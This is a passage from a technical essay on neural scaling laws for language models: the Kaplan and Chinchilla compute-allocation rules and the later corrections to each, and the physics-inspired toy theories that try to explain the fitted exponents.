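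L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and B is now a fitted constant instead of a batch size. This method gave C<sup>0.46</sup>. All three estimates supported the advice that a developer who doubles the size of the model should also double the data.

They tested the advice on Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Using the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, against 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and on all but four of 62 tasks in another collection. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. This comparison is stronger evidence than any of the fitted exponents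 because it tested the prediction on a model far larger than those used for the fits. However, the team acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare.

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A developer with ten times that compute who followed the 2020 rule would make the model 5.4 times as large (10<sup>0.73</sup>) and use 1.9 times as much data (10<sup>0.27</sup>). Under Chinchilla's rule, a well-balanced model and its data should each grow by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. But GPT-3 was not well balanced by that standard, because the best ratio in the DeepMind experiments was about 20 tokens per parameter.

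| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Ten times the compute, 2020 rule | 940 billion | 560 billion | 0.6 |
| Ten times the compute, Chinchilla's ratio | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion | 20 |

Under Chinchilla's rule, the developer should train a slightly smaller model than GPT-3 and use all the extra compute to train on more text. The 2020 rule influenced the largest models of 2020 to 2022, which had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters and most of which were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

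### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference in exponents to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. The 2020 team scheduled this decline over the full length of its long runs, then used the loss at earlier points, when the rate was still high, as the result for shorter runs. These losses were worse than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached. The explanation is plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues never showed that the schedule caused the difference in exponents.

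Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it with more than 900 training runs. They began by imitating the 2020 set-up, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then removed one suspected fault after another. The best model size grew as a power of C, and the table gives the exponent at each stage for two collections of web text.

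| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Original 2020 result, before its authors' own correction for batch size | 0.88 |
| Imitation of the 2020 set-up | 0.84–0.86 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decline | 0.50–0.52 |

The largest change came from how the 2020 team counted parameters and compute. It left out a language model's embedding, the table that turns each possible token into a list of numbers, and its last layer, which turns the network's output back into a score for each token. This omission hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models of the imitation the last layer accounted for about 90 percent of the compute.

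The next problem was the warm-up, the first steps of training, when the learning rate usually rises from a very low value. In the 2020 runs it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Many small models should have stopped before the warm-up was over, so they trained for too long. The batches were also too large for small models, which had enough compute for only a few hundred steps. The 2020 team had noticed this and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered its exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Hoffmann's team had suspected that the 2020 exponent was off because the decline in the learning rate wasn't matched to the length of each run, but fixing that lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

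All three faults did so much damage because they distorted the results for small models more than for large ones, and would have faded away as models grew. On logarithmic axes, an error that affects every model by the same percentage moves a line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that shrinks as models grow tilts the line. The tilt then looks like a law of nature, and advice based on the line gets worse the further anyone extends it.

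Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the point about counting almost entirely with algebra. They estimated that a network with N parameters outside the embedding has about 47,500 × N<sup>1/3</sup> inside it. At 10 million parameters outside the embedding, the 2020 method of counting would therefore omit half the model, but at 1.5 billion it would omit less than 4 percent. They then generated artificial training curves from Chinchilla's formula, over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and counted parameters in the 2020 way. The true relation under that count is not a power law, but over that range it was close enough to one that a fit gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

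The two explanations agree on the main cause but not on how much of the error it accounts for. Pearce and Song confirmed theirs with five tiny models of under 5 million parameters and did not find the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, so their breakdown of the error deserves more weight. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats an older account, which attributes the 2020 error to extrapolating from the early part of training instead of from finished runs.

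Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because, with them included, networks of different depths followed different lines and the trend was "somewhat obscured". With embeddings excluded, the lines merged into one. Physicists who study phase transitions often look for a variable that makes scattered measurements fall on a single curve, and take the result as a sign that they have found the right variable. Here, the variable that gave the tidiest curve for loss against size led to the wrong conclusion about how to allocate compute. Physics training encourages this kind of choice, but whether it led Kaplan and colleagues to make it is a guess.

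The caveats in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also came close to identifying the error. The researchers wrote that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs and might have failed to tune some other important setting. Developers seem to have paid less attention to these caveats than to the 0.73 exponent, which they used to justify building enormous models.

### Errors in Chinchilla's own fit

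The correction also had to be corrected. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, refitted the formula with the floor E. The DeepMind team had not released its data, so the Epoch AI team recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit |
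|---|---|---|
| Floor E, nats per token | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's version of the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20, the ratio that its other two methods supported. The formula's margins of error were also far too narrow. The growth exponent was given as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The published paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates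 the data term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

The 2020 rule still fails under the corrected fit, which agrees with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. The corrected formula also gives a rough estimate of how much compute the rule wastes. For the developer with ten times GPT-3's compute, it predicts a loss of 1.96 nats for the 940-billion-parameter model that the 2020 rule recommends and 1.93 for the 160-billion-parameter one. The difference is small, but this close to the minimum possible loss, even small improvements take a lot of compute. With the better split between parameters and data, the developer could reach 1.96 with a little under 40 percent of the compute. These figures are only indicative, because they extend the formula to models about ten to sixty times larger than any used in the fit.

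### The conjecture about the entropy of language

Kaplan and colleagues also made a more speculative claim in the 2020 paper, based on a contradiction they found in their own laws. If compute grows and developers follow the 0.73 rule, data grows only slowly, as about C<sup>0.27</sup>. Under the law for data, the loss can then fall no faster than about C<sup>−0.03</sup>, but under the law for compute it falls as C<sup>−0.05</sup>. The two lines have to cross, and beyond the crossing the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They put the crossing at about 10<sup>4</sup> petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

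The team concluded that the laws would fail before that point. More boldly, they suggested that by then a model might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, so that 1.7 nats would be roughly the entropy of text per token. Entropy here means the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can always know what a writer will put next.

No study seems to have tested this directly, but later results count against it. Gopher and Chinchilla each used about 6,700 petaflop-days of compute, close to the predicted crossing. If models had little left to learn from language at that point, dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data could not have helped much, yet Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is still about 0.16 nats above the floor.

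The crossing came mostly from the wrongly fitted exponent in the allocation rule, not from a property of language as conjectured. If data grows as C<sup>0.5</sup>, as Chinchilla's results imply, then the 2020 law for data lets the loss fall as C<sup>−0.0475</sup>. That is almost parallel to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, so the two lines don't meet at any practical amount of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also interpreted the floor as the entropy of natural text. Their original fit put it at 1.69 nats, which seems to support that interpretation, but the corrected value is 1.82. Even without the correction, the agreement between the two teams' numbers would have meant little, because the teams measured different text in different units.

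### Why losses from different studies are hard to compare

Loss in nats per token depends on how long the tokens are, because a longer token contains more text to predict. Tokens in the 2020 dataset averaged 4.3 characters, so a loss of 1.7 nats per token is about 0.40 nats per character. If another team's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, made them 5 characters long, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of 1.98 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the constants in their formulas, such as 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>, have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the tokenizer.

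Loss also depends on the text. Repetitive legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and careful filtering changes how predictable a collection is. Porian and colleagues trained a model with about one petaflop-day of compute and reached a loss of 2.94, while the 2020 law gives about 2.67 for the same compute. This gap doesn't show that the 2020 models were better, because the two teams trained and tested on different collections of web pages.

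Researchers can remove the tokenizer's effect by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, as the DeepMind team did when it compared Chinchilla with Gopher. Both models also have to be tested on the same text, which neither should have seen in training. The team warned that some test passages were more likely to appear in Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large as Gopher's. Comparing slopes is safer because changing the tokenizer multiplies every loss by roughly the same factor. This leaves the exponent of a pure power law unchanged, though a floor in the formula would change by that factor too.

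### Who found the power laws first

Researchers had found that loss falls as a power law before 2020. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported such laws from experiments at Baidu, the Chinese search company, that used about 50 years of processor time. The team trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset. In every case the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.066 for models that predicted words and about 0.094 for models that predicted characters. Two quite different network designs had almost the same exponent, so the better design reduced the error without increasing the exponent.

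Much of what these physicists are known for is already in this work. The Baidu team said that a company could use predictable curves to work out how much data and computing power it needed to reach a given accuracy. The team also treated any departure from the line as a sign of a fault in training, and found that adjusting the settings usually closed much of the gap. Kaplan later described this debugging rule as his own. The Baidu paper also divided the learning curve into three regions, and in the last one the error levels off because some of it is irreducible. The 2020 formulas had no such floor, although the researchers who fitted them knew that the trend must flatten eventually.

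Evidence for power laws predates Baidu's paper. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 language study whose results appear to follow a power law, and a 2016 speech recognition paper, with Dario Amodei as its first author, that found a power law for a model of fixed size. They also cite physics research from the early 1990s that used statistical mechanics to derive power-law learning curves for simple networks, with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2. The form was right, but the exponents were far larger than those Baidu measured on real tasks, which mostly fell between 0.07 and 0.35.

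Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to their own. They added the transformer, a much wider range of model sizes and, above all, compute as a variable, which let them ask how best to use a given amount of it. Everyone who trains large models now has to answer that question, but the 2020 team's answer was the part of their work that needed the largest correction. The Baidu results also disagreed with theirs on how much more data a larger model needs. In Baidu's word models, doubling the model's size went with about 2.7 times the data, while Kaplan's team thought that about 1.7 times was enough to avoid overfitting, or learning the training text too closely.

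It is hard to credit physics with the discovery, because at least one industrial laboratory already routinely looked for straight lines on logarithmic axes. A better case for the physicists is that they took the line seriously over a much longer range, and that OpenAI was willing to spend money on what it implied.

### Judging power laws by eye

Statisticians have long complained that scientists find power laws too easily. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew three samples of 100 numbers, one from a power law and two from other distributions, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They concluded that a straight line is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a power law. They also showed that fitting a line to such a plot can give a badly wrong exponent with a misleadingly small margin of error. In one test, the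 fit gave an exponent of 1.5 ± 0.1 when the true value was 2.5. Newman works in a physics department, so the warning comes partly from inside physics.

Clauset and colleagues, though, studied how often values of different sizes occur, such as how many cities have a million people or ten million. The trouble there comes largely from the very large values, which are rare and noisy. A loss curve relates two quantities that the researcher measures in a controlled experiment, and anyone who doubts a point on it can train another model. The statistical tests that Clauset and colleagues recommend and their estimates of the bias therefore do not apply directly to loss curves.

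Their more general advice, to compare the power law with other curves that could fit the same points, does apply. The 2020 team compared it mainly with logarithms, and judged the power law better "at a qualitative level". The alternative that mattered was a power law with a floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C<sup>−0.178</sup>. When the total loss is 3 nats, it falls with a slope of 0.07 on logarithmic axes, close to the 0.057 that the 2020 team first measured. At 2 nats, the slope is only 0.016. Someone who saw only the early part could fit a convincing straight line and extrapolate it wrongly. Pearce and Song got a similarly small exponent, 0.066 to 0.069, when they fitted the 2020 formula, which has no floor, to artificial data that had one.

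The 2020 paper's well-known plot of loss during training has a related problem. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI who posts as BlancheMinerva, compared it with the training record of her group's 20-billion-parameter model. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?* she worked out that the striking drops in the plot would all fall within the first 0.25 percent of that model's training, before it could spell.

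Extrapolation has nevertheless passed a harder test than any check of fit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the developers predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. They fitted the curve L = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, a power law with a floor, to smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and it predicted the final loss with high accuracy. The formula came from a 2020 paper with Henighan as first author and Kaplan as a co-author, so two of the physicists had added the missing constant within a year. The GPT-4 result is strong evidence that small runs can predict loss, provided that developers train every model in the series in the same way, but it does not show whether the loss predicts what a model can do.

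### What developers use now

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter remains the usual reference point, and researchers were still testing how well it holds up in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay each time someone uses the model, and larger models cost more to run, so many developers train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests.

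The corrected formula shows why training a smaller model on more tokens is worthwhile. A developer with ten times GPT-3's compute could train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or 200 tokens per parameter, instead of 160 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion. The estimated loss would rise by only about 0.01 nats, and the model would cost roughly a third as much to run. The 2020 paper had already noted that a smaller model makes sense when running costs matter, and that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

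Researchers are still revising the formula. Chinchilla's version adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The 2020 version puts both terms inside one bracket and raises their sum to a power, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026), subtitled "Chinchilla's Exponents Meet Kaplan's Coupling", combines the two approaches. On one large set of training runs, its error was 0.41 against 0.77 for Chinchilla's formula within the range of the data, and 0.47 against 1.48 when predicting larger models. For predictions far outside the range, it was barely better, at 2.32 against 2.46.

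## Toy models that try to explain the scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues hoped somebody would find a "statistical mechanics" underlying their fitted formulas. Several physicists, including Kaplan himself, Roberts, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, have tried to supply one, nearly all of them starting with a toy model.

Quite different mechanisms produce power laws, so it is easy to build a toy model that yields one. It is harder to calculate the exponent from something researchers can measure separately, or to predict an effect nobody has looked for yet.

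### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) gave a geometric explanation in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, three months after the scaling paper. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but far fewer quantities, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, account for most of the differences between such photographs. The photographs lie on a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pictures. The surface's dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

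Sharma and Kaplan assumed that a network divides this surface into small cells and fits a flat approximation in each.

1. If the cells have side s, it takes about s<sup>−d</sup> of them to cover the surface. The number of parameters N limits the number of cells, so N is roughly s<sup>−d</sup>.
2. A flat approximation to a smooth curve is off by an amount proportional to s<sup>2</sup>. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s<sup>4</sup>.
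3. Since s is N<sup>−1/d</sup>, the loss falls as N<sup>−4/d</sup>.

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 75 percent on a two-dimensional surface but by only 7 percent on a 40-dimensional one. A high dimension would also explain why the trend lasts so long, because halving the width of the cells in 40 dimensions takes about a trillion times as many parameters.

To test the idea on data whose dimension they could choose, they used random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d inside the students from the distances between neighbouring points, and it almost equalled 4 divided by the fitted exponent. They also built a teacher that added together two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The combined function has nine inputs, but a student can learn the two parts separately, so the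 theory implies that only the six-input function should set the exponent. The experiment agreed with this prediction, which nobody could have made from the known curves alone.

The theory fit language models less well. The 2020 exponent for parameters implied a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This does not contradict the theory, which only says that the exponent should be at least 4/d, but it leaves the exponent largely unexplained. Sharma and Kaplan wrote that an exact match "would have been more exciting". One early layer of the network gave a dimension of 50 to 80, but they did not use it because that layer does not reflect what the model needs to predict the next token.

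Later work widened the gap between the dimension the theory implies and the measured one. The theory applies to the part of the loss above the floor, which has an exponent of about 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. That exponent implies a dimension of about 11, roughly an eighth of the measured value.

### Two reasons for a power law

Sharma and Kaplan then developed the theory with three researchers at Google. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of scaling. In resolution-limited scaling, the scarce resource, whether data or parameters, determines how finely the network can divide the surface, and the exponent is proportional to 1/d. In variance-limited scaling, the resource is already plentiful, and adding more only reduces random error, as when a pollster interviews more people. The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks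 as 1/D, or as 1 over the network's width, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data.

That was a new prediction for deep networks on realistic data, and it held. Bahri and colleagues trained networks of about a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about a hundred examples, and found exponents close to 1 across several network designs and image datasets. The result is less impressive than it sounds because averaging almost anything gives the same exponent. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls it "trivial scaling", and adds that variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling are not separate regimes. At any moment, the resource that is the bottleneck has a resolution-limited exponent and the other has a variance-limited one.

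The informative exponent, which depends on d, matched the prediction well for teacher networks but less clearly for real images. One experiment suggested that the inputs matter more than the task. Grouping the 100 classes of an image collection into broader categories did not change the exponent, while adding noise to the images in another collection strongly affected how performance scaled.

Bahri and colleagues also worked out a linear model, in which the network only learns how to weight a fixed set of features. The exponent depends on the data's spectrum, a list of how much the data varies along each independent direction, from most to least. If the i-th entry falls as i<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, the loss falls as a power law with exponent α in both the amount of data and the number of parameters. The paper was about where the exponents come from rather than how to allocate compute, but equal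 exponents imply that a developer should increase data and parameters together, as Chinchilla showed a year later.

### A model that physicists could solve

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) was the most literal answer to the request for a statistical mechanics. All three authors had positions in physics departments, and they compared their work to deriving thermodynamics from the behaviour of molecules. Their network applies fixed, random nonlinear functions to the data, and training adjusts only how it combines the results. They could therefore calculate the loss when both the dataset and the model are large. They used diagrams from theoretical physics, which let them avoid some long proofs in the earlier literature.

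Their model reproduces the power laws and the plateau that appears when data or parameters run short, but only if the data's spectrum is itself a power law. Random data that varies equally in every direction gives no scaling law. The nonlinear functions matter because they extend the spectrum's power law over more features than the raw data has. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) analyses how this extension works.

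In Maloney and colleagues' model, with suitable safeguards against overfitting, it is best to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. They noted that this agreed with Chinchilla, published earlier that year, and warned that their result might not apply to networks that learn their own features. They also assumed that training always reaches the exact optimum, so the model cannot show the effect of compute, the variable that made the 2020 laws useful.

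They assumed that a finite number of hidden variables generates the data, and made a new prediction that power-law scaling stops when either the dataset or the model outgrows that number. Nobody had seen this happen in language models, and nobody knows how many such variables natural text would have, so the prediction doesn't specify when or at what size scaling would stop.

### Skills in discrete chunks

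Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained the scaling laws without using geometry. They assumed that a model learns separate skills or facts, each of which it either has or lacks, and named them quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. Some skills help on many more tokens than others, and a well-trained model learns the common ones first. If the frequency of the k-th skill falls as k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, the loss above the floor falls as n<sup>−α</sup>, where n is the number of skills learned.

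If α is 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Dividing each by 1.645, the sum of the whole series, makes them add up to 1. The most common skill then matters for 61 percent of tokens, the tenth for 0.61 percent and the hundredth for 0.0061 percent. Suppose also that the model's loss on a token is 5 nats without the relevant skill and 1 nat with it, and that learning a skill takes 100 examples.

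| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Average loss, nats | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.024 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0024 | 160 million |

Learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss above the 1-nat floor to a tenth, matching the predicted n<sup>−1</sup>. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this excess loss also falls as N<sup>−1</sup>. It falls more slowly with data, as D<sup>−1/2</sup>, because each new skill is rarer than the one before, and learning ten times as many takes a hundred times as much text. In general, the excess loss falls with data as D<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>.

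Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task. Each input consisted of 100 random bits and a switch that selected one of 500 subtasks. The network had to determine whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, contained an odd number of ones. When the subtask frequencies followed a power law, the average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted line, but the loss on any single subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Smooth overall progress can therefore hide many abrupt gains, a possibility that the 2020 paper had raised without offering a mechanism.

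The evidence from real models was weaker. The researchers tested Pythia, a series of open models of different sizes, and found some tokens on which the loss fell at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several. They suggested that most predictions draw on many skills, though they conceded that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. In one group, the task was to continue a sequence of numbers.

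The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24 (with an uncertainty of at least 0.2), while the slope predicted from the loss curve was −1.08. The prediction was also shaky because it depends on how the loss curve is fitted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Pythia losses with a floor below which the loss cannot fall, as the skills theory also assumes, and the exponent nearly doubled. That changes the predicted slope to about −1.15, but the measurement is too rough to distinguish −1.15 from −1.08.

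The formula for data is easier to test, and it predicts poorly. It always gives data a smaller exponent than parameters. From the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for parameters, it predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged one likely cause. In their model, parameters and data limit the number of skills separately, whereas larger real networks also learn more from the same data.

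### Features that share space

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, describes a toy network that compresses a list of features into a smaller number of internal dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list. The network was not originally about scaling. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the other two outputs receive −0.5 each, which the network's nonlinear function turns into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. When two are active together, both are reconstructed at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur at the same time.

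Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, modified this network so they could control how much superposition it used. With little superposition, it stored only the most frequent features. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, and its exponent obeyed the same rule as in the skills theory, which Ziming Liu had also helped to develop.

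With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, because a direction's unit length is spread across m coordinates. The loss therefore fell as 1/m, whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly, provided they were not too uneven.

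They compared this with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The final layer has one direction for each token, and the squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The loss above the floor fell as a power of 1/m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, converted to width, is 0.88.

None of the physicists' theories had matched large language models this closely before, but the match does not establish the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, objects that the measurements concern the final layer and do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network. Bahri and colleagues also derived an exponent of 1 in width, but from random error. Liu and colleagues reply that this explanation applies to networks with more parameters than their data requires, whereas language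 models usually have fewer. A better test would be to change the amount of interference in a real model and see whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Most of these theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Language has many power laws, such as Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In January 2026 Barkeshli, a physicist at the University of Maryland and Meta, and two colleagues removed the power laws from the data to test whether they are necessary.

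They drew a random graph of 8,192 points and 53,292 links, so that each point had about 13 neighbours on average. A walker moved from point to point, choosing each neighbour with equal probability, and the list of points it visited became a sequence of tokens. Nothing in this data follows a power law. All tokens are about equally common, and the statistical dependence between two tokens decays exponentially with the distance between them. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths to predict the walker's next step, trying 14 learning rates and three random seeds for each setting.

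The loss still fell as a power law towards a floor. As the model grew, the average squared error of the power-law fits was about 7 times smaller than that of the best exponential curves (1.07 × 10<sup>−8</sup> against 7.03 × 10<sup>−8</sup>). As the data grew, it was about 24 times smaller (8.86 × 10<sup>−8</sup> against 2.13 × 10<sup>−6</sup>).

They then made the data gradually more like language. They trained the same kind of network on sequences from a model that predicted each token only from the one before it, then on text generated by transformers with one and two layers, and finally on real web pages.

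| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Pairs of tokens taken from language | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The loss followed a power law throughout, but the exponents changed with the data. This removes the main argument for the theories that rely on power laws in language, which was that the loss must get its shape from a power law in the data. Those theories may still be right about language, since a power law in the data can be sufficient without being necessary. The dimension theory has a different problem, because a walk over separate points has no obvious smooth surface to divide. Strong superposition does not need power-law frequencies, so it remains possible, but Barkeshli and colleagues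 did not test it on their graphs.

The study has its own weaknesses. The only alternative curve it tested was an exponential, and the fitted exponents depended on which range of points the team included. The graph results also required careful tuning of the learning rate. The team suggested that power laws might develop inside the network during training even when the data has none, which would make the older theories partly right.

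### Predicting an exponent from text

A month later, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went back to power laws in language and used them to calculate an exponent. Their theory is about how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

The connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n<sup>−β</sup>. A model trained on P tokens can only detect connections stronger than the random noise in its sample, which is proportional to P<sup>−1/2</sup>, so the distance over which it can use context grows as P<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. If β were 1, four times the data would double that distance. Each extra token of context makes the next one easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n<sup>−γ</sup>. The gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss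 therefore shrinks as P<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

They measured γ as about 0.33 in a collection of simple children's stories and 0.27 in Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers of two designs from scratch, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rate, especially for models that could process longer contexts. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. When they rescaled these loss curves using the two measured exponents, the curves approximately coincided.

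Nobody had previously predicted the data exponent of a modern language model on real text without fitting anything to the loss curve. The prediction still depends partly on the models, however. Most long passages never occur twice, so the team could not measure γ by counting and instead estimated it from the losses of trained transformers. Three transformer designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is mostly a property of the text. The theory covers only scaling with data, and the team tested it on small text collections.

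Other researchers still derive scaling from word frequencies. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solved a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, through a narrow bottleneck. The calculated curves closely match experiments on two text collections. Given the random-graph study, this kind of match shows only that Zipf's law can produce scaling, and leaves open whether it does so in large models.

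### Loss curves that collapse onto one

The theories so far concern the loss at the end of training. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues found a pattern in the loss throughout training. They trained small models of different sizes on tasks such as predicting chess moves, then rescaled each loss curve by its final value and by the fraction of training completed. The rescaled curves differed from one another by less than repeated runs of the same model did.

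If loss follows a power law, training runs of different sizes are likely to have loss curves of the same shape. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as D<sup>−0.37</sup>, where D is the number of training tokens, and the learning rate stays constant. Halfway through training, the loss above the floor is 2<sup>0.37</sup>, or 1.29, times its final value, whether the run uses a billion tokens or a trillion. The usual decline in the learning rate bends the curves, but in the same way at every size if the other settings are right.

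*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the chip company Cerebras on models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed when models of different sizes had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse, because their developers varied the last two. At 234 tokens per parameter, the curves of the larger Cerebras models also diverged from the others late in training, because their loss on the training text had improved too much. Their loss on unseen text improved as expected.

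The shared curve shows what a healthy training run should look like. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical fault made the run depart from the curve well before the raw loss began to rise, which happened only after 90 percent of training. Joel Hestness, a co-author, had led the 2017 Baidu study that treated departures from a power law as signs of a fault.

A neat merged curve had misled the 2020 team about how to count parameters. The method worked better here because the teams could check the merged curve against new runs. But the collapse onto one curve doesn't explain any of the exponents, because the argument for it assumes a power law.

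### Prediction and reproduction

A theory with one adjustable parameter can easily match one fitted exponent, so the table's prediction column matters more than its exponent column.

| Theory | Exponent | Prediction beyond the known curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | 4/d | Exponents for teacher networks with two separate parts | Correct, but far off for language |
| Random error | 1 | The same exponent for any data or design | Correct, but true of most averages |
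| Solvable random features | Set by the data's spectrum | Scaling ends at the number of hidden variables | Untested |
| Discrete skills | α for parameters, α/(α+1) for data | Data has the smaller exponent | Contradicted by Chinchilla's fit |
| Strong superposition | 1 in width | Overlaps between tokens fall as 1/m | Roughly correct, but the cause of the loss is uncertain |
| Statistics of text | γ/(2β) for data | The exponent for a given collection of text | Correct on two small collections |

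The solvable model had the most complete mathematics but added the least to what experiments had already found. The dimension theory made riskier predictions, and its failure on language was informative. The theory based on the statistics of text gave the best result, and it started from measurements of real data instead of an artificial substitute. That fits Zdeborová's complaint that physicists' early models ignored the structure of data. The results also give Casper some support, since the theories did best on tasks their inventors had designed and were less accurate on the one that developers care about.

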